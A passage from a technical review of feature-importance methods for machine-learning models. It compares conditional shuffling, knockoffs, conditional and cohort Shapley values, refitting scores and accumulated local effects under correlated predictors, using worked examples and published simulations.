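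In simulations with 500 cases and eight predictors, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for two predictors with a correlation of 0.75. The median p-value for each independent predictor was well above 0.5. The test also detected extrapolation for two predictors that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which have zero correlation but depend strongly on each other. At a correlation of 0.25, the results were less clear, and most p-values were too high to suggest extrapolation.

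The test becomes less useful as the number of predictors grows, because distances between points become more alike. In datasets of 50 to 150 cases, Foote and Krizanc found that the test lost its ability to detect dependent predictors as they increased the number of predictors from 10 to 250. Studies of gene activity often have thousands of predictors. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the predictors into a smaller number of interpretable groups.

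An analyst who detects extrapolation still has to decide which score to use instead. Foote and Krizanc treat conditional permutation importance as the correct choice, but in one of their own simulations, neither conditional nor free shuffling ranked the predictors in line with their coefficients. The outcome was the sum of eight predictors with equal coefficients, six of them in correlated groups of three and two independent. Free shuffling ranked the two independent predictors last, and conditional shuffling ranked them first.

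## Can importance be measured without leaving the data, by resampling or refitting?

An analyst can avoid unrealistic cases by drawing substitute values that fit the other predictors, or by retraining the model to work without the missing value. Both approaches take more computation than unrestricted shuffling because they require fitting at least one more model. Most of these methods also lower the scores of correlated predictors, so they replace the extrapolation problem with the compensation effect.

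### Shuffling residuals

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* describes a simple form of conditional shuffling. The analyst regresses X_j on the other predictors, which splits each value of X_j into a prediction and a residual, then shuffles the residuals and adds them back to the predictions to get the substitute values. In the running example, where X1 = 0.9·X2 + e, this replaces only e and gives X1 its conditional score of 0.38.

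The method assumes that the residuals have the same distribution at all values of the other predictors. This is true of normal predictors but not of many others. Suppose X1 and X2 are uniform between 0 and 1 and linked by a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.95. When X2 is 0.99, the predicted X1 is about 0.98. Residuals of 0.1 are common in the middle of the range, but adding one to this prediction gives an X1 of 1.08, which is impossible.

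Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling on a transformed scale:

1. Replace each value of each predictor by its normal score, the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Train a flexible regression that predicts the normal score of X_j from the normal scores of the other predictors.
3. Shuffle the residuals of this regression and add them back to its predictions.
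4. Convert the results back to the original scale of X_j, again by matching percentiles.

At X2 = 0.99, the predicted normal score of X1 is 2.21. A typical residual of 0.3 raises it to 2.51, which converts back to an X1 of 0.994. This conversion can never produce a value outside the observed range of X_j.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases have the same joint distribution as the real ones if the predictors follow a Gaussian copula, meaning their normal scores are jointly normal. Without that condition, each new value is possible by itself but the combination may not be. Foote and Krizanc's example of the sine and cosine of a random angle shows how badly the method can fail. The real points lie on a circle, and for any value of the sine, positive and negative cosines are equally likely. A regression of the cosine on the sine therefore always predicts zero, so shuffling the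 residuals is the same as shuffling the cosines themselves, which can move points off the circle.

In the ten-predictor test with a correlation of 0.9, Borgonovo and colleagues compared the new scores with reference values they calculated from the true function.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Reference conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 1 | 0.033 |
| X3, X4, X5 | 1 | 0.176 |
| X6 | 0 | 0 |
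| X7 | 0.5 | 0.044 |
| X8 | 0.8 | 0.112 |
| X9 | 1.2 | 0.253 |
| X10 | 1.5 | 0.395 |

(Exact algebra gives 0.167 for X3, X4 and X5, so their reference value is about 5 per cent too high.) Averaged over 50 simulated datasets, the scores for the linear model and the neural network nearly matched these values. The forest's scores varied more. The forest fitted the data less well than the other two, and better substitutes cannot correct a poor fit.

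The test favoured the method because the test's correlated predictors follow a Gaussian copula, as the proof requires. To succeed, the method also had to rank X1 and X2 below X7, although their coefficients are twice as large as X7's.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a predictor that can be swapped with the original without changing the joint distribution of all the predictors and their knockoffs. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select relevant predictors while limiting the share of false discoveries. To compute an importance score, the analyst generates knockoffs for all the predictors without using Y, then replaces X_j with its knockoff instead of a shuffled value. Borgonovo and colleagues generate the knockoffs from the normal scores and convert them back to the original scale, which gives a similar guarantee under a Gaussian copula. In the ten-predictor test, the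 results were again close to the reference values for the linear model and the network, and more variable for the forest.

A knockoff has the correct distribution given the other predictors, but it doesn't have to be independent of the value it replaces. The usual construction for normal predictors makes each knockoff as weakly correlated with its original as the definition allows. In the running example, this gives X1 a score of 0.40, slightly above the conditional score of 0.38. With r = 0.5, the knockoff score is 2, the same as with free shuffling, while the conditional score is 1.5. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the knockoff and conditional scores as equal, which is a good approximation only when the correlation is strong.

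Both transformed methods need predictors with a numerical order. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, describe software that also offers samplers built from decision trees, which can handle categories such as the island where a penguin lives but take longer to run. They compared their normal-distribution sampler with another package's on bicycle rentals, after coding all the categories as numbers. The two packages disagreed about the conditional importance of the year and of whether it was a working day. Burk and colleagues think this probably happened because the samplers differ slightly and neither is suitable for the data.

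### Estimating conditional Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values need an expected prediction for every subset, which *shapr* estimates in two main ways.

The first method draws values for the absent predictors and averages the model's predictions. The Gaussian version draws them from a normal distribution with the means and correlations of the data. The copula version converts each predictor to normal scores before drawing values. Either version can generate unrealistic cases if the assumed distribution is wrong.

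The second approach trains another regression to predict f(x) from the known predictors alone. With squared error, the best such regression is the conditional value function itself. In the running example, regressing f on X2 gives the correct 0.9·x2. This approach evaluates f only at real cases. However, the extra regression may fit badly, and the analyst needs either one regression per subset or a single model that handles all subsets. According to *shapr*, sampling subsets in complementary pairs and correcting their weights can match the accuracy of ordinary Kernel SHAP sampling with 5 to 50 per cent as many subsets.

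*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN for these regressions. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It makes predictions on a new table without further training, so the analyst can apply it to one subset after another.

Olsen and Christensen first simulated eight normal predictors with known conditional distributions and a model with curved effects and interactions. Methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data were the most accurate, as expected, since the data were normal. They were notably less accurate when the predictors had a skewed distribution. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 it also beat methods that learn the conditional distribution with trees or neural networks.

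The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the squared difference between f(x) and the estimated value of each subset, averaged over subsets and cases. The conditional value function minimises this error, so the measure cannot justify choosing conditional over marginal values. The table gives the error and running time for three of their five datasets.

| Dataset | Model explained | Best other method | TabPFN |
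|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 predictors | Smooth, nonlinear | 1.180 in 12 hours | 1.142 in 4 minutes |
| Diabetes, 10 predictors | Linear | 0.126 in 2 seconds | 0.125 in 12 minutes |
| Wine, 11 predictors | Random forest | 0.071 in 9 hours | 0.129 in 29 minutes |

The times are not directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors. On the diabetes data, plain linear regressions did almost as well in two seconds. On the wine data, the best method was itself a random forest, and TabPFN did worse than even the simple Gaussian method, whose error was 0.118. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse for models with abrupt steps, such as forests, but here its error was 80 per cent higher. They recommend choosing a regression that resembles the model being explained.

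The number of subsets remains a problem. A fifth dataset had 14 predictors, which makes 16,384 subsets. Explaining 162 cases with TabPFN took about 11 hours in its fastest setting and three days in its standard one.

### Retraining the model

Refitting avoids the need for a sampler. The analyst can drop X_j and retrain the model, or shuffle X_j in the training data and then retrain. Hooker and Mentch note that shuffling keeps the number of predictors the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically. Unlike ordinary permutation importance, this method does not use the original model to predict from shuffled values. A third variant draws X_j conditionally before retraining. In the ten-predictor test, with ten datasets of 200 cases, Hooker and Mentch found that conditional shuffling and all three kinds of refitting ranked the predictors in the same order, apart from random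 variation. All four methods ranked X1 and X2 lower when these two predictors became correlated.

Burk and colleagues use random forests and 5,000 simulated cases to illustrate the difference from free shuffling. The outcome is 2·X1 + X3 plus a little noise. X2 does not affect the outcome, but its correlation with X1 is 0.8.

| Predictor | Free shuffling | Knockoffs | Drop and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
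| X1 | 6.67 | 3.06 | 0.75 |
| X2 | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| X3 | 1.82 | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of X1 to X3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The last column is on a different scale, so it is best to compare ratios. The squared coefficients have a ratio of 4. Multiplying this by 1 − r² = 0.36 gives 1.44, the ratio we expect from exact conditional shuffling or refitting. The usual knockoff construction should give 1.6, which is close to what Burk and colleagues found.

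Refitting requires training one additional model per predictor, or several if the algorithm involves randomness. It also evaluates these new models rather than the existing one. A bank that wants to know how its current model uses income would instead learn how well a new model predicts without income.

The learning algorithm can also distort the score. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, simulated a linear outcome with 21 correlated predictors and estimated refitting importance with random forests. Even after they corrected for the compensation effect, the scores were too low and fell further as the correlation increased, because the forests had flattened the predictor's effect. Fitting a linear regression first and then training a forest on its residuals largely solved the problem, but the simulated outcome was linear, which suits that approach.

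### Removing the correlation from refitting importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman correct for the compensation effect as Hooker and Mentch suggest, by dividing the refitting score by the variance of X_j that the other predictors do not explain. This correction is only partial outside linear models.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, had earlier proposed a more general solution. Their decorrelated LOCO is the value that refitting importance would have if X_j were independent of the other predictors, while each kept its own distribution and the outcome depended on them in the same way:

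decorrelated LOCO = E[(f(X_j′, X_-j) − f_0(X_-j))²].

Here f is the true average of Y given the predictors, X_j′ is a marginal draw of X_j, and f_0(X_-j) is the average of f over such draws. In the running example, f_0 is 0.5·X3 and the score of X1 is 1 at any correlation. The score is the marginally sampled counterpart of the total index, and it equals half the marginal permutation importance of a perfect model. It therefore requires values of f at the same unrealistic combinations of predictors as free shuffling does. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" for this reason.

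One way to avoid those combinations is to assume a form for f, such as b·X_j + g(X_-j), where g can be any function. The score is then b²·Var(X_j), and the analyst can estimate b in three steps:

1. Predict Y from X_-j and keep the residuals.
2. Predict X_j from X_-j and keep those residuals too.
3. Regress the first set of residuals on the second.

In the running example, both sets of residuals equal X1 − 0.9·X2, apart from noise in Y, so b = 1. All three regressions use only real cases. In regions without data, the method relies on the assumption that X_j has a straight-line effect with the same slope everywhere. A more flexible version allows the slope to change with the other predictors, and replacing X_j with several of its powers allows curved effects.

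Verdinelli and Wasserman tested the estimates on four simulated problems with 10,000 cases each, and counted how often the confidence intervals contained the true score. With forests and no assumption about the form of f, the intervals contained it in 75, 0, 21 and 5 per cent of simulations on the four problems respectively. With the changing-slopes version and additive regressions, the figures were 97, 92, 98 and 85 per cent. But that version's figure for the first problem was only 30 per cent with forests instead of additive regressions, and its figure for the fourth was zero with linear regressions. By 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman preferred the simpler method of dividing the refitting score.

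Verdinelli and Wasserman also disagree with users of Shapley values about how to score perfectly correlated predictors. If d identical predictors carry an effect b, Shapley effects give each of them b²/d, which is close to zero when d is large. The decorrelated score stays at b², but its confidence interval becomes infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it is more sensible to report that the importance of any one of these predictors cannot be estimated. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether a score should ignore correlation depends on what one wants importance to capture. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) sides with Verdinelli and Wasserman. In its simulations, Shapley values and ordinary refitting gave low scores to predictors with a correlation of 0.8, and the paper treats these scores as underestimates.

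### Comparing only real records

Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues advocate, uses no artificial cases and does not retrain the model. To explain the prediction for one case, it defines the value of a subset of predictors as the average prediction among observed cases that resemble that case on every predictor in the subset. Adding a predictor to the subset narrows this cohort. The Shapley formula then gives each predictor a share of the difference between the final cohort's average and the overall average.

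In the earlier example of 100 workers, a model that ignores age might predict 1 for workers with long experience and 0 for the rest. Its average prediction is 0.4. For a worker in their twenties, the cohort of the same age contains 50 people, all with short experience, so its average is 0. The cohort with the same experience also has an average of 0. Whichever predictor comes first lowers the average by 0.4, and the second then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, age and experience each receive −0.2.

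Cohort Shapley gives credit to predictors the model does not use, as conditional Shapley values do. Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage for checking fairness. They apply the method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They had no access to the program, but used its predictions to estimate how much of each one to attribute to race, which the program had not used. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) adds that two identical predictors always receive equal credit, whichever one the model used.

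The analyst has to decide what counts as similar, and this choice can determine the result. If the definition is so narrow that no other case matches the target on even one predictor, every cohort contains only the target. Whichever predictor comes first then accounts for the whole difference between the target's prediction and the average, so all the predictors receive equal credit, even those unrelated to the prediction. If the definition is too broad, the final cohort includes cases with quite different predictions, and the credits no longer add up to that difference. As with other Shapley values, exact calculation requires every subset of predictors, though each step only averages stored predictions.

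### Scoring correlated predictors together

An analyst who does not need to separate X1 from X2 can shuffle them as a pair, moving both values together from one case to another. In the running example, the pair is independent of X3, so every shuffled case is realistic and the analyst needs no sampler. The joint score is 2·Var(X1) = 2, four times the score of X3, whereas the conditional scores put both X1 and X2 below X3. The joint score shows that the information X1 and X2 share matters most, but not which of the two the model uses.

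Joint shuffling also measures whether two effects reinforce or cancel each other. Free shuffling gives X1 and X2 a score of 2 each if their coefficients are (1, 1), and also if they are (1, −1). The joint scores are

2·Var(X1 + X2) = 7.6 and 2·Var(X1 − X2) = 0.4.

In the second model, the two terms nearly cancel in real cases, so the pair contributes little to the predictions.

When the right group is not obvious, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one predictor, repeatedly adding the one most correlated with the group, and plotting the refitting importance at each step. In the running example, the score is 0.19 for X1 alone, 1 after adding X2, and 1.25 after adding X3. The first increase, 0.81, is the information that X1 and X2 share. Adding a predictor can never lower the score, so comparing groups of different sizes favours the larger ones.

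### Which methods keep the compensation effect?

Without the compensation effect, X1 would score four times as much as X3 in the running example, because its coefficient is twice as large.

| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 | Ratio of X1 to X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual or transformed shuffling | 0.38 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Knockoffs | 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Drop and retrain | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
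| Conditional Shapley, mean square | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Refitting score divided by unexplained variance | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |

The first three methods keep the effect, although knockoffs lose it at weaker correlations. Conditional and cohort Shapley values keep a milder form of it and give X2 some of the credit that X1 loses. Joint shuffling removes it for the pair but does not score X1 separately.

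Only the last two methods in the table remove the effect for X1 alone. This requires knowing how the prediction would change if X1 varied over its full range while X2 stayed fixed. At a correlation of 0.9, few real cases provide this information, so the analyst has to either evaluate the model outside the region the data cover or assume a form for the function there.

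## How is importance computed from accumulated local effects?

Even when X1 and X2 are strongly correlated, many real cases show how a prediction changes when X1 moves a little and X2 stays fixed. Accumulated local effects (ALE) use only these small changes and add them up into a curve over X1's full range. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) introduced the curve as a way to plot a predictor's effect. Zhu and Apley later built importance scores from it.

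### From small changes to a curve

The calculation for a predictor X_j has five steps:

1. Divide the range of X_j into K intervals that contain about the same number of observations.
2. Move each observation to the lower and upper ends of its own interval, leaving its other predictors alone, and record the change in f between the two ends.
3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. For any value x, add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x.
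5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

As the intervals become narrower, the curve for a smooth f approaches

ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[slope of f in X_j | X_j = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the smallest value of X_j up to x.

In the running example, f = X1 + 0.5·X3, the slope in X1 is 1 everywhere, so the ALE function of X1 is x1 however strongly the predictors are correlated. The ALE function is flat for X2, which does not appear in f, and 0.5·x3 for X3. If a predictor enters f only through its own term f_j, its ALE function always equals f_j, apart from a constant.

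Partial dependence, an older method from Jerome Friedman, sets X_j to x in every observation and averages the predictions. This is marginal sampling, so it uses the same unrealistic combinations as free shuffling. Averaging the predictions only among cases with X_j close to x avoids these combinations, but the average then includes the effects of correlated predictors. For X2 in the running example, it gives the line 0.9·x2, although f does not contain X2. ALE also averages over cases with similar values of X_j, but it averages differences between predictions. The two predictions in each difference have the same values of the other predictors, so any part of f that does not involve X_j cancels.

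Apley and Zhu tested accumulated local effects (ALE) curves on 200 observations of two predictors that lay close to the line x2 = x1. They trained a decision tree with 100 leaves on the outcome X1 + X2². The ALE curves were close to the true line for X1 and parabola for X2. Partial dependence was much too high for small values of X1, because it used the tree's predictions where X1 was low and X2 was high, a region with no data. They then trained neural networks on 50 noisy datasets of the same kind. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

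A neural network for hourly bicycle rentals showed a similar contrast, although the true curve is unknown. The partial dependence curve for rentals keeps rising with the "feeling temperature", even above 40°C. The ALE curve peaks at about 26°C and then falls, which Apley and Zhu consider more plausible.

ALE also requires less computation than partial dependence. It evaluates f at two points for each of the n observations, so it needs 2n evaluations regardless of the number of intervals. Partial dependence needs n evaluations for each point on the curve, or 100n for a curve with 100 points.

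### Scores for main effects and pairs

The simplest ALE importance score is the variance of the curve over the data:

main-effect score = Var[ALE_j(X_j)].

In the running example, the scores are 1 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.25 for X3, whatever the correlation. They equal the mean squares of the marginal Shapley values, but computing them does not require evaluating f far from the data.

The main-effect score can miss interactions. In the earlier example, where the slope of X2 is −6 or +6 depending on the sign of X3, the ALE curve of X2 is flat, so its score is zero.

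Apley and Zhu define a second-order ALE function to capture interactions between pairs of predictors. They divide the ranges of two predictors into a grid of cells and move each observation to the four corners of its cell. The effect of X_j along the top edge of the cell minus its effect along the bottom edge measures the interaction there. They average these differences within each cell, add up the averages over the grid, and subtract the main effects, which leaves a surface that shows only the interaction. In the bicycle data, the surface for hour and weather showed that bad weather reduced rentals most during rush hour.

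Zhu and Apley's second-order score is the variance of a predictor's main-effect curve plus all its pairwise surfaces. It leaves out interactions among three or more predictors. Zhu and Apley check whether these matter by adding up the average prediction, all the main-effect curves and all the pairwise surfaces, then calculating the share of the variance of f that the sum explains. If the share is close to 1, the second-order score is nearly complete. The number of evaluations rises quickly with the number of predictors, because each pair needs 4n evaluations and ten predictors form 45 pairs.

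### Keeping the individual changes apart

Path ALE importance covers interactions of every order but needs only 2n evaluations per predictor. Zhu and Apley skip the averaging step. They take one individual change from each interval, join these changes end to end into a curve, and repeat this until they have used all the changes. The score is the variance of the curve heights over all curves and values of X_j.

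Their example is

f = x1 + x2 + 2·(x1 − 0.5)·(x2 − 0.5),

with independent predictors that are uniform between 0 and 1. The slope of f in x1 is 1 + 2·(x2 − 0.5) = 2·x2. With five equal intervals, moving an observation across its interval changes f by 0.04 if x2 = 0.1, by 0.2 if x2 = 0.5 and by 0.36 if x2 = 0.9.

The slope averages 1, so the ALE curve is x1 − 0.5 and the main-effect score is its variance, 1/12. To get the path score, we join changes with the same x2, which gives a line for each value of x2:

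g = 2·x2·(x1 − 0.5).

These lines are steep for observations with high x2 and almost flat for those with low x2. They all cross zero at x1 = 0.5, so their average height is zero and their variance is

E[4·X2²]·E[(X1 − 0.5)²] = 4/3 × 1/12 = 1/9.

The total-effect score exceeds the main-effect score by 1/9 − 1/12 = 1/36. This is the variance of the interaction term, 4 × 1/12 × 1/12.

The result depends on where the curves cross. A sum of changes shows how far each curve rises or falls but not its starting height, so the analyst has to choose a centre c where all the curves equal zero. In this example, the variance is

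1/9 + (0.5 − c)²/3.

Setting all the lines to zero at the left edge would raise the score from 0.11 to 0.19, although the model is the same. Zhu and Apley centre the lines at the point that minimizes the variance, which in their experiments was usually close to the mean of X_j. The main-effect score does not depend on the centre, because moving a single curve up or down does not change its variance.

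### Why the total is never below the main effect

The law of total variance splits the variance of the path heights into two parts:

Var[g] = Var[E(g | X_j)] + E[Var(g | X_j)].

The first part comes from the average height of the paths at each value of X_j. The average of the summed changes equals the sum of the average changes, so this average height is the ALE curve, apart from a constant, and the first part is the main-effect score. This holds for any way of joining the changes that uses each one once, because each interval's changes then come from the observations in that interval.

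The second part measures how far apart the paths are at the same value of X_j. It cannot be negative, so the total-effect score is at least as large as the main-effect score. The scores are equal only if the paths coincide, meaning the slope of f in X_j does not depend on the other predictors. X_j then has no interactions, and both scores equal Var[f_j(X_j)]. In the worked example, the variance between the paths is (x1 − 0.5)²/3 at each x1, and its average over x1 is 1/36.

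Zhu and Apley treat the second part as a measure of how strongly X_j interacts with other predictors, but it also depends on the correlation between them. Suppose f = X1·X2, where both predictors are standard normal with correlation r. The slope in x1 is x2, which averages r·x1 at a given x1. Adding up these average slopes gives a curved main effect, r·x1²/2, which leads to the scores in the table.

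| Correlation r | Main-effect score, r²/2 | Total-effect score, 1 − r²/2 | Difference, 1 − r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.19 |

The formula for f is the same in every row, but as r rises to 0.9, the total-effect score falls by 40 per cent and the apparent interaction by 81 per cent. When X1 and X2 are almost equal, they change together and f is nearly x1². ALE assigns half of the resulting change in f to each predictor. The two theorems in Zhu and Apley's paper guarantee a score that does not depend on correlation, but only for predictors without interactions. For this model, path ALE importance has a mild form of the compensation effect.

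### How to join the changes

In the worked example, we could join changes with the same x2 because there was only one other predictor. With more predictors, an analyst may not know which of them interact with X_j. Zhu and Apley propose two ways to decide which changes belong on the same path.

The first quantile path consists of the smallest change in each interval, the second path of the second smallest, and so on. This method works well if f is smooth. In the worked example, sorting the changes by size is the same as sorting them by x2.

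Sorting goes wrong when the predictions contain random errors, because it puts errors in the same direction on the same path. Suppose f = x1 + x2 plus an independent error at every point, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and there are 100 equal intervals. The true change across an interval is 0.01, but the measured change also includes the difference between two errors, which has a standard deviation of 0.014. A path made from the 95th percentile of each interval therefore rises by about 0.033 per interval, more than three times the true rate. The total-effect score comes to 0.25 instead of 0.083, although the underlying function has no interaction.

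If the errors along each path were independent, they would partly cancel and add only 0.005 to the score. But joining the changes at random would also cancel real interactions, because it removes nearly all the variance between the paths. In the worked example with 100 intervals, it would reduce the interaction's contribution from 0.028 to 0.0008. Sorting the changes by size gives the highest variance of any way of joining them.

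Zhu and Apley's connected paths are a compromise. They join changes from observations with similar values of the other predictors, especially those that interact with X_j. The method splits the observations in all the intervals at the same time:

1. In each interval, place all the observations in one group.
2. For each other predictor X_m, divide the group in every interval at that group's median of X_m, and compare the average change in f between the two halves.
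3. Add up the absolute differences over all intervals, and split on the predictor with the largest sum.
4. Repeat the procedure for the lower halves and for the upper halves, until each group has one observation per interval. Each final set of groups is a path.

Zhu and Apley illustrate this with 20 observations, four intervals and the model f = x1 + x2 + x3 + 2·x1·x2. The change due to x1 is proportional to 1 + 2·x2, so splitting on X2, but not on X3, separates large changes from small ones. The procedure produces five paths of four observations each, and the observations within a path have similar values of X2.

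Connected paths reduce the effect of noise because sorting by the other predictors doesn't select for errors in one direction. They reduce it further if the model's predictions are the same where two neighbouring changes meet, since the error at the end of one change then cancels the error at the start of the next. Matching predictions are likely in a forest with large leaves. Zhu and Apley found no substantial inflation of quantile paths for neural networks, which are usually smooth, but sometimes found it for forests and boosted trees.

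The splitting rule can miss some interactions. If the slope in X1 depends on the product of two other predictors that are centred at zero and independent of each other, splitting the data at the median of either one leaves the average change the same in both halves. The rule therefore doesn't favour either predictor, and the procedure may join unrelated changes, which makes the total-effect score too low.

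### Predictors without a natural order

Moving a predictor in small steps requires its values to have an order, which predictors such as weather type or occupation may not have. Grömping (2020) names this as a limitation of ALE in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*. Zhu and Apley order the categories so that those with similar values of the other predictors are adjacent. Each pair of adjacent categories forms an interval, and for every observation in the pair, the method sets the predictor to each of the two categories in turn. Intervals can then contain very different numbers of observations, so for connected paths the method averages changes in the intervals with more observations and reuses the same change on several paths in those with fewer.

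This order keeps extrapolation as low as possible, but reordering can't help when a predictor has only two categories. In the earlier example of 100 workers, experience has two bands, so there is only one interval. Evaluating every worker in both bands takes 200 evaluations, and 50 of them, a quarter, describe workers in their twenties with thirty years' experience. Free shuffling makes a fifth of the rows impossible. ALE therefore does not protect against extrapolation for yes-or-no predictors that depend strongly on the others.

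### Two indices that do not accumulate

Borgonovo and colleagues use the same intervals and the same small changes, but square the changes instead of adding them up into a curve. Their first index is half the average squared change:

½·Σ P(X_j in interval k)·E[(change across interval k)² | X_j in interval k].

This copies the formula for the total index but replaces the random draw of X_j with a move across one interval. As a result, its value depends on the width of the intervals. If f has a constant slope b in a predictor between 0 and 1, and there are K equal intervals, every change is b/K and the index is

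b²/(2K²).

With b = 1, the index is 0.005 for 10 intervals and 0.00005 for 100, and it approaches zero as the grid becomes finer. The variance of the ALE curve is b²/12 for any K, apart from small rounding effects, because the curve on a finer grid adds up more changes, each of them smaller.

If all predictors have the same grid, the index can still rank them correctly. But a predictor with two values always has one interval (K = 1). A yes-or-no predictor with a coefficient of 0.1 would score 0.005, a hundred times as much as a continuous predictor with a coefficient of 1 and 100 intervals.

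The second index divides each change by the width of its interval before squaring:

(1/K)·Σ E[(change across interval k / width of interval k)²]·Var(X_j)/Var(Y).

For the linear function, each ratio is b, so the index is b²·Var(X_j)/Var(Y) for any grid. The formula does not restrict the average to observations in the interval, so applying it literally would move observations across the whole range and bring back extrapolation. In their experiments, however, Borgonovo and colleagues took the changes from an ALE implementation, which uses only observations in the interval.

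Dividing by the width solves the problem for smooth functions, but for trees it makes the index grow with the number of intervals. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 when a uniform predictor passes 0.5. Only one interval contains the jump, and the ratio there is K. If Y = f, the second index is K/3, so going from 10 to 100 intervals raises it from 3.3 to 33, while the first index falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The variance of the ALE curve stays at about 0.25, the variance of f. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that the values of their indices are sensitive to the grid.

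### Does ALE avoid extrapolation?

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, which defines these indices, concludes that the first index still suffers from extrapolation. In the ten-predictor test with a correlation of 0.9, its values and ranking were far from those of the total indices. But they would differ even if the model were exactly right everywhere, because the first index gives X1 and X3 equal scores when their coefficients are equal, while the total index of X1 is about a fifth of that of X3. The comparison therefore does not show that extrapolation caused the difference.

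The width of the outer intervals is a better reason for doubt, because it can move observations far from the real data. Suppose we have 1,000 observations of two standard normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9, and we divide X1 into ten intervals of 100 observations. The top interval runs from about 1.3 to the largest value, typically about 3.2. An observation with x1 = x2 = 1.4 moves to x1 = 3.2 while x2 stays at 1.4. Among real cases with x2 = 1.4, X1 averages 1.26 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the new point is more than four standard deviations from that average. Using 100 intervals shortens these moves but leaves only ten observations to average in each interval.

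The review *Dataset* (2024) lists instability across intervals as the main disadvantage of ALE. *RHALE* (2023), which proposes a refinement of ALE, attributes the remaining errors in its test to approximation rather than to the definition of the curve. An analyst can check for this problem by repeating the calculation with different numbers of intervals, since each repetition requires only 2n evaluations per predictor.

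### Curves that bend with the correlation

Grömping's main objection would apply even if the model extrapolated perfectly. She uses the model

f = 200 + X1 − 0.5·X2 + 0.1·X1·X2,

where X1 has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and X2 has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The partial dependence curve of X2 is a straight line with slope 0.5 at any correlation. The ALE curve is the same line when the predictors are independent, but it bends downwards when their correlation is −0.9 and upwards when it is 0.9. *Model Interpretation* (2018) derives the same kind of bend for a similar model. Grömping asks whether a plot of a main effect should behave in this way.

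The bend accurately describes the cases that occur. With a correlation of −0.9, X1 averages 13.6 when X2 is 40, so increasing X2 by one unit there raises f by 0.86. When X2 is 60, X1 averages only 6.4 and the increase is 0.14. The partial dependence slope of 0.5 averages over all values of X1, including those that rarely occur with the given X2. Both curves describe f correctly, but a reader who sees only the ALE curve could conclude that f contains a squared term in X2. In this example, the bend raises the importance score only from 6.25 to 6.66. In the earlier example of f = X1·X2, the whole main-effect score came from such a bend.

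Some of the evidence for ALE depends on how one answers Grömping's question. *RHALE* reports that partial dependence is systematically misleading for correlated predictors, even without estimation error. Its example contains interactions, so the result depends on treating the average over realistic cases as the true effect. A simulation in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) is more useful here because it gives two highly correlated predictors equally strong but opposite effects on the risk of death. ALE curves for a random forest showed both effects, but partial dependence curves did not. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends ALE as a robust alternative when inputs are strongly correlated, and partial dependence when they are independent.

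### What the accumulated curve means

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) argues that the curve for a single predictor is hard to interpret under strong correlation, and that only a plot of both correlated predictors makes sense. Apley and Zhu similarly warn that the curve does not show what would happen if X_j moved across its full range while the other predictors stayed fixed, because the model is unreliable at most of those points. They recommend reading the curve as a convenient way to join many local effects.

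This warning also applies to the importance scores, which are variances over the full range. For the Boston regression that predicted impossible house prices, a score computed from small changes near real houses could not reveal the errors that scrambling ZN would cause.

Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, shows that an ALE curve can be read causally as a sum of natural direct effects. Each effect is the average change in the outcome if X1 changed while the other predictors kept the values they would have had without the change. This reading requires that no common cause influences both X1 and the other predictors. In the lending example, education could violate this condition by affecting both income and postcode, but the curve would still describe the lender's program correctly.

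Zhao also shows that the result can depend on how an analyst defines the predictors. Let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips coded −1 or 1, and let f = X2, so X1 has no effect. Now replace X2 with Z = X1·X2, which is also a coin flip independent of X1. The same predictions become f = X1·Z, so X1 takes part in an interaction and its total-effect score is positive. Marginal permutation importance and other scores that vary one predictor while holding the rest fixed have the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer them to ALE.

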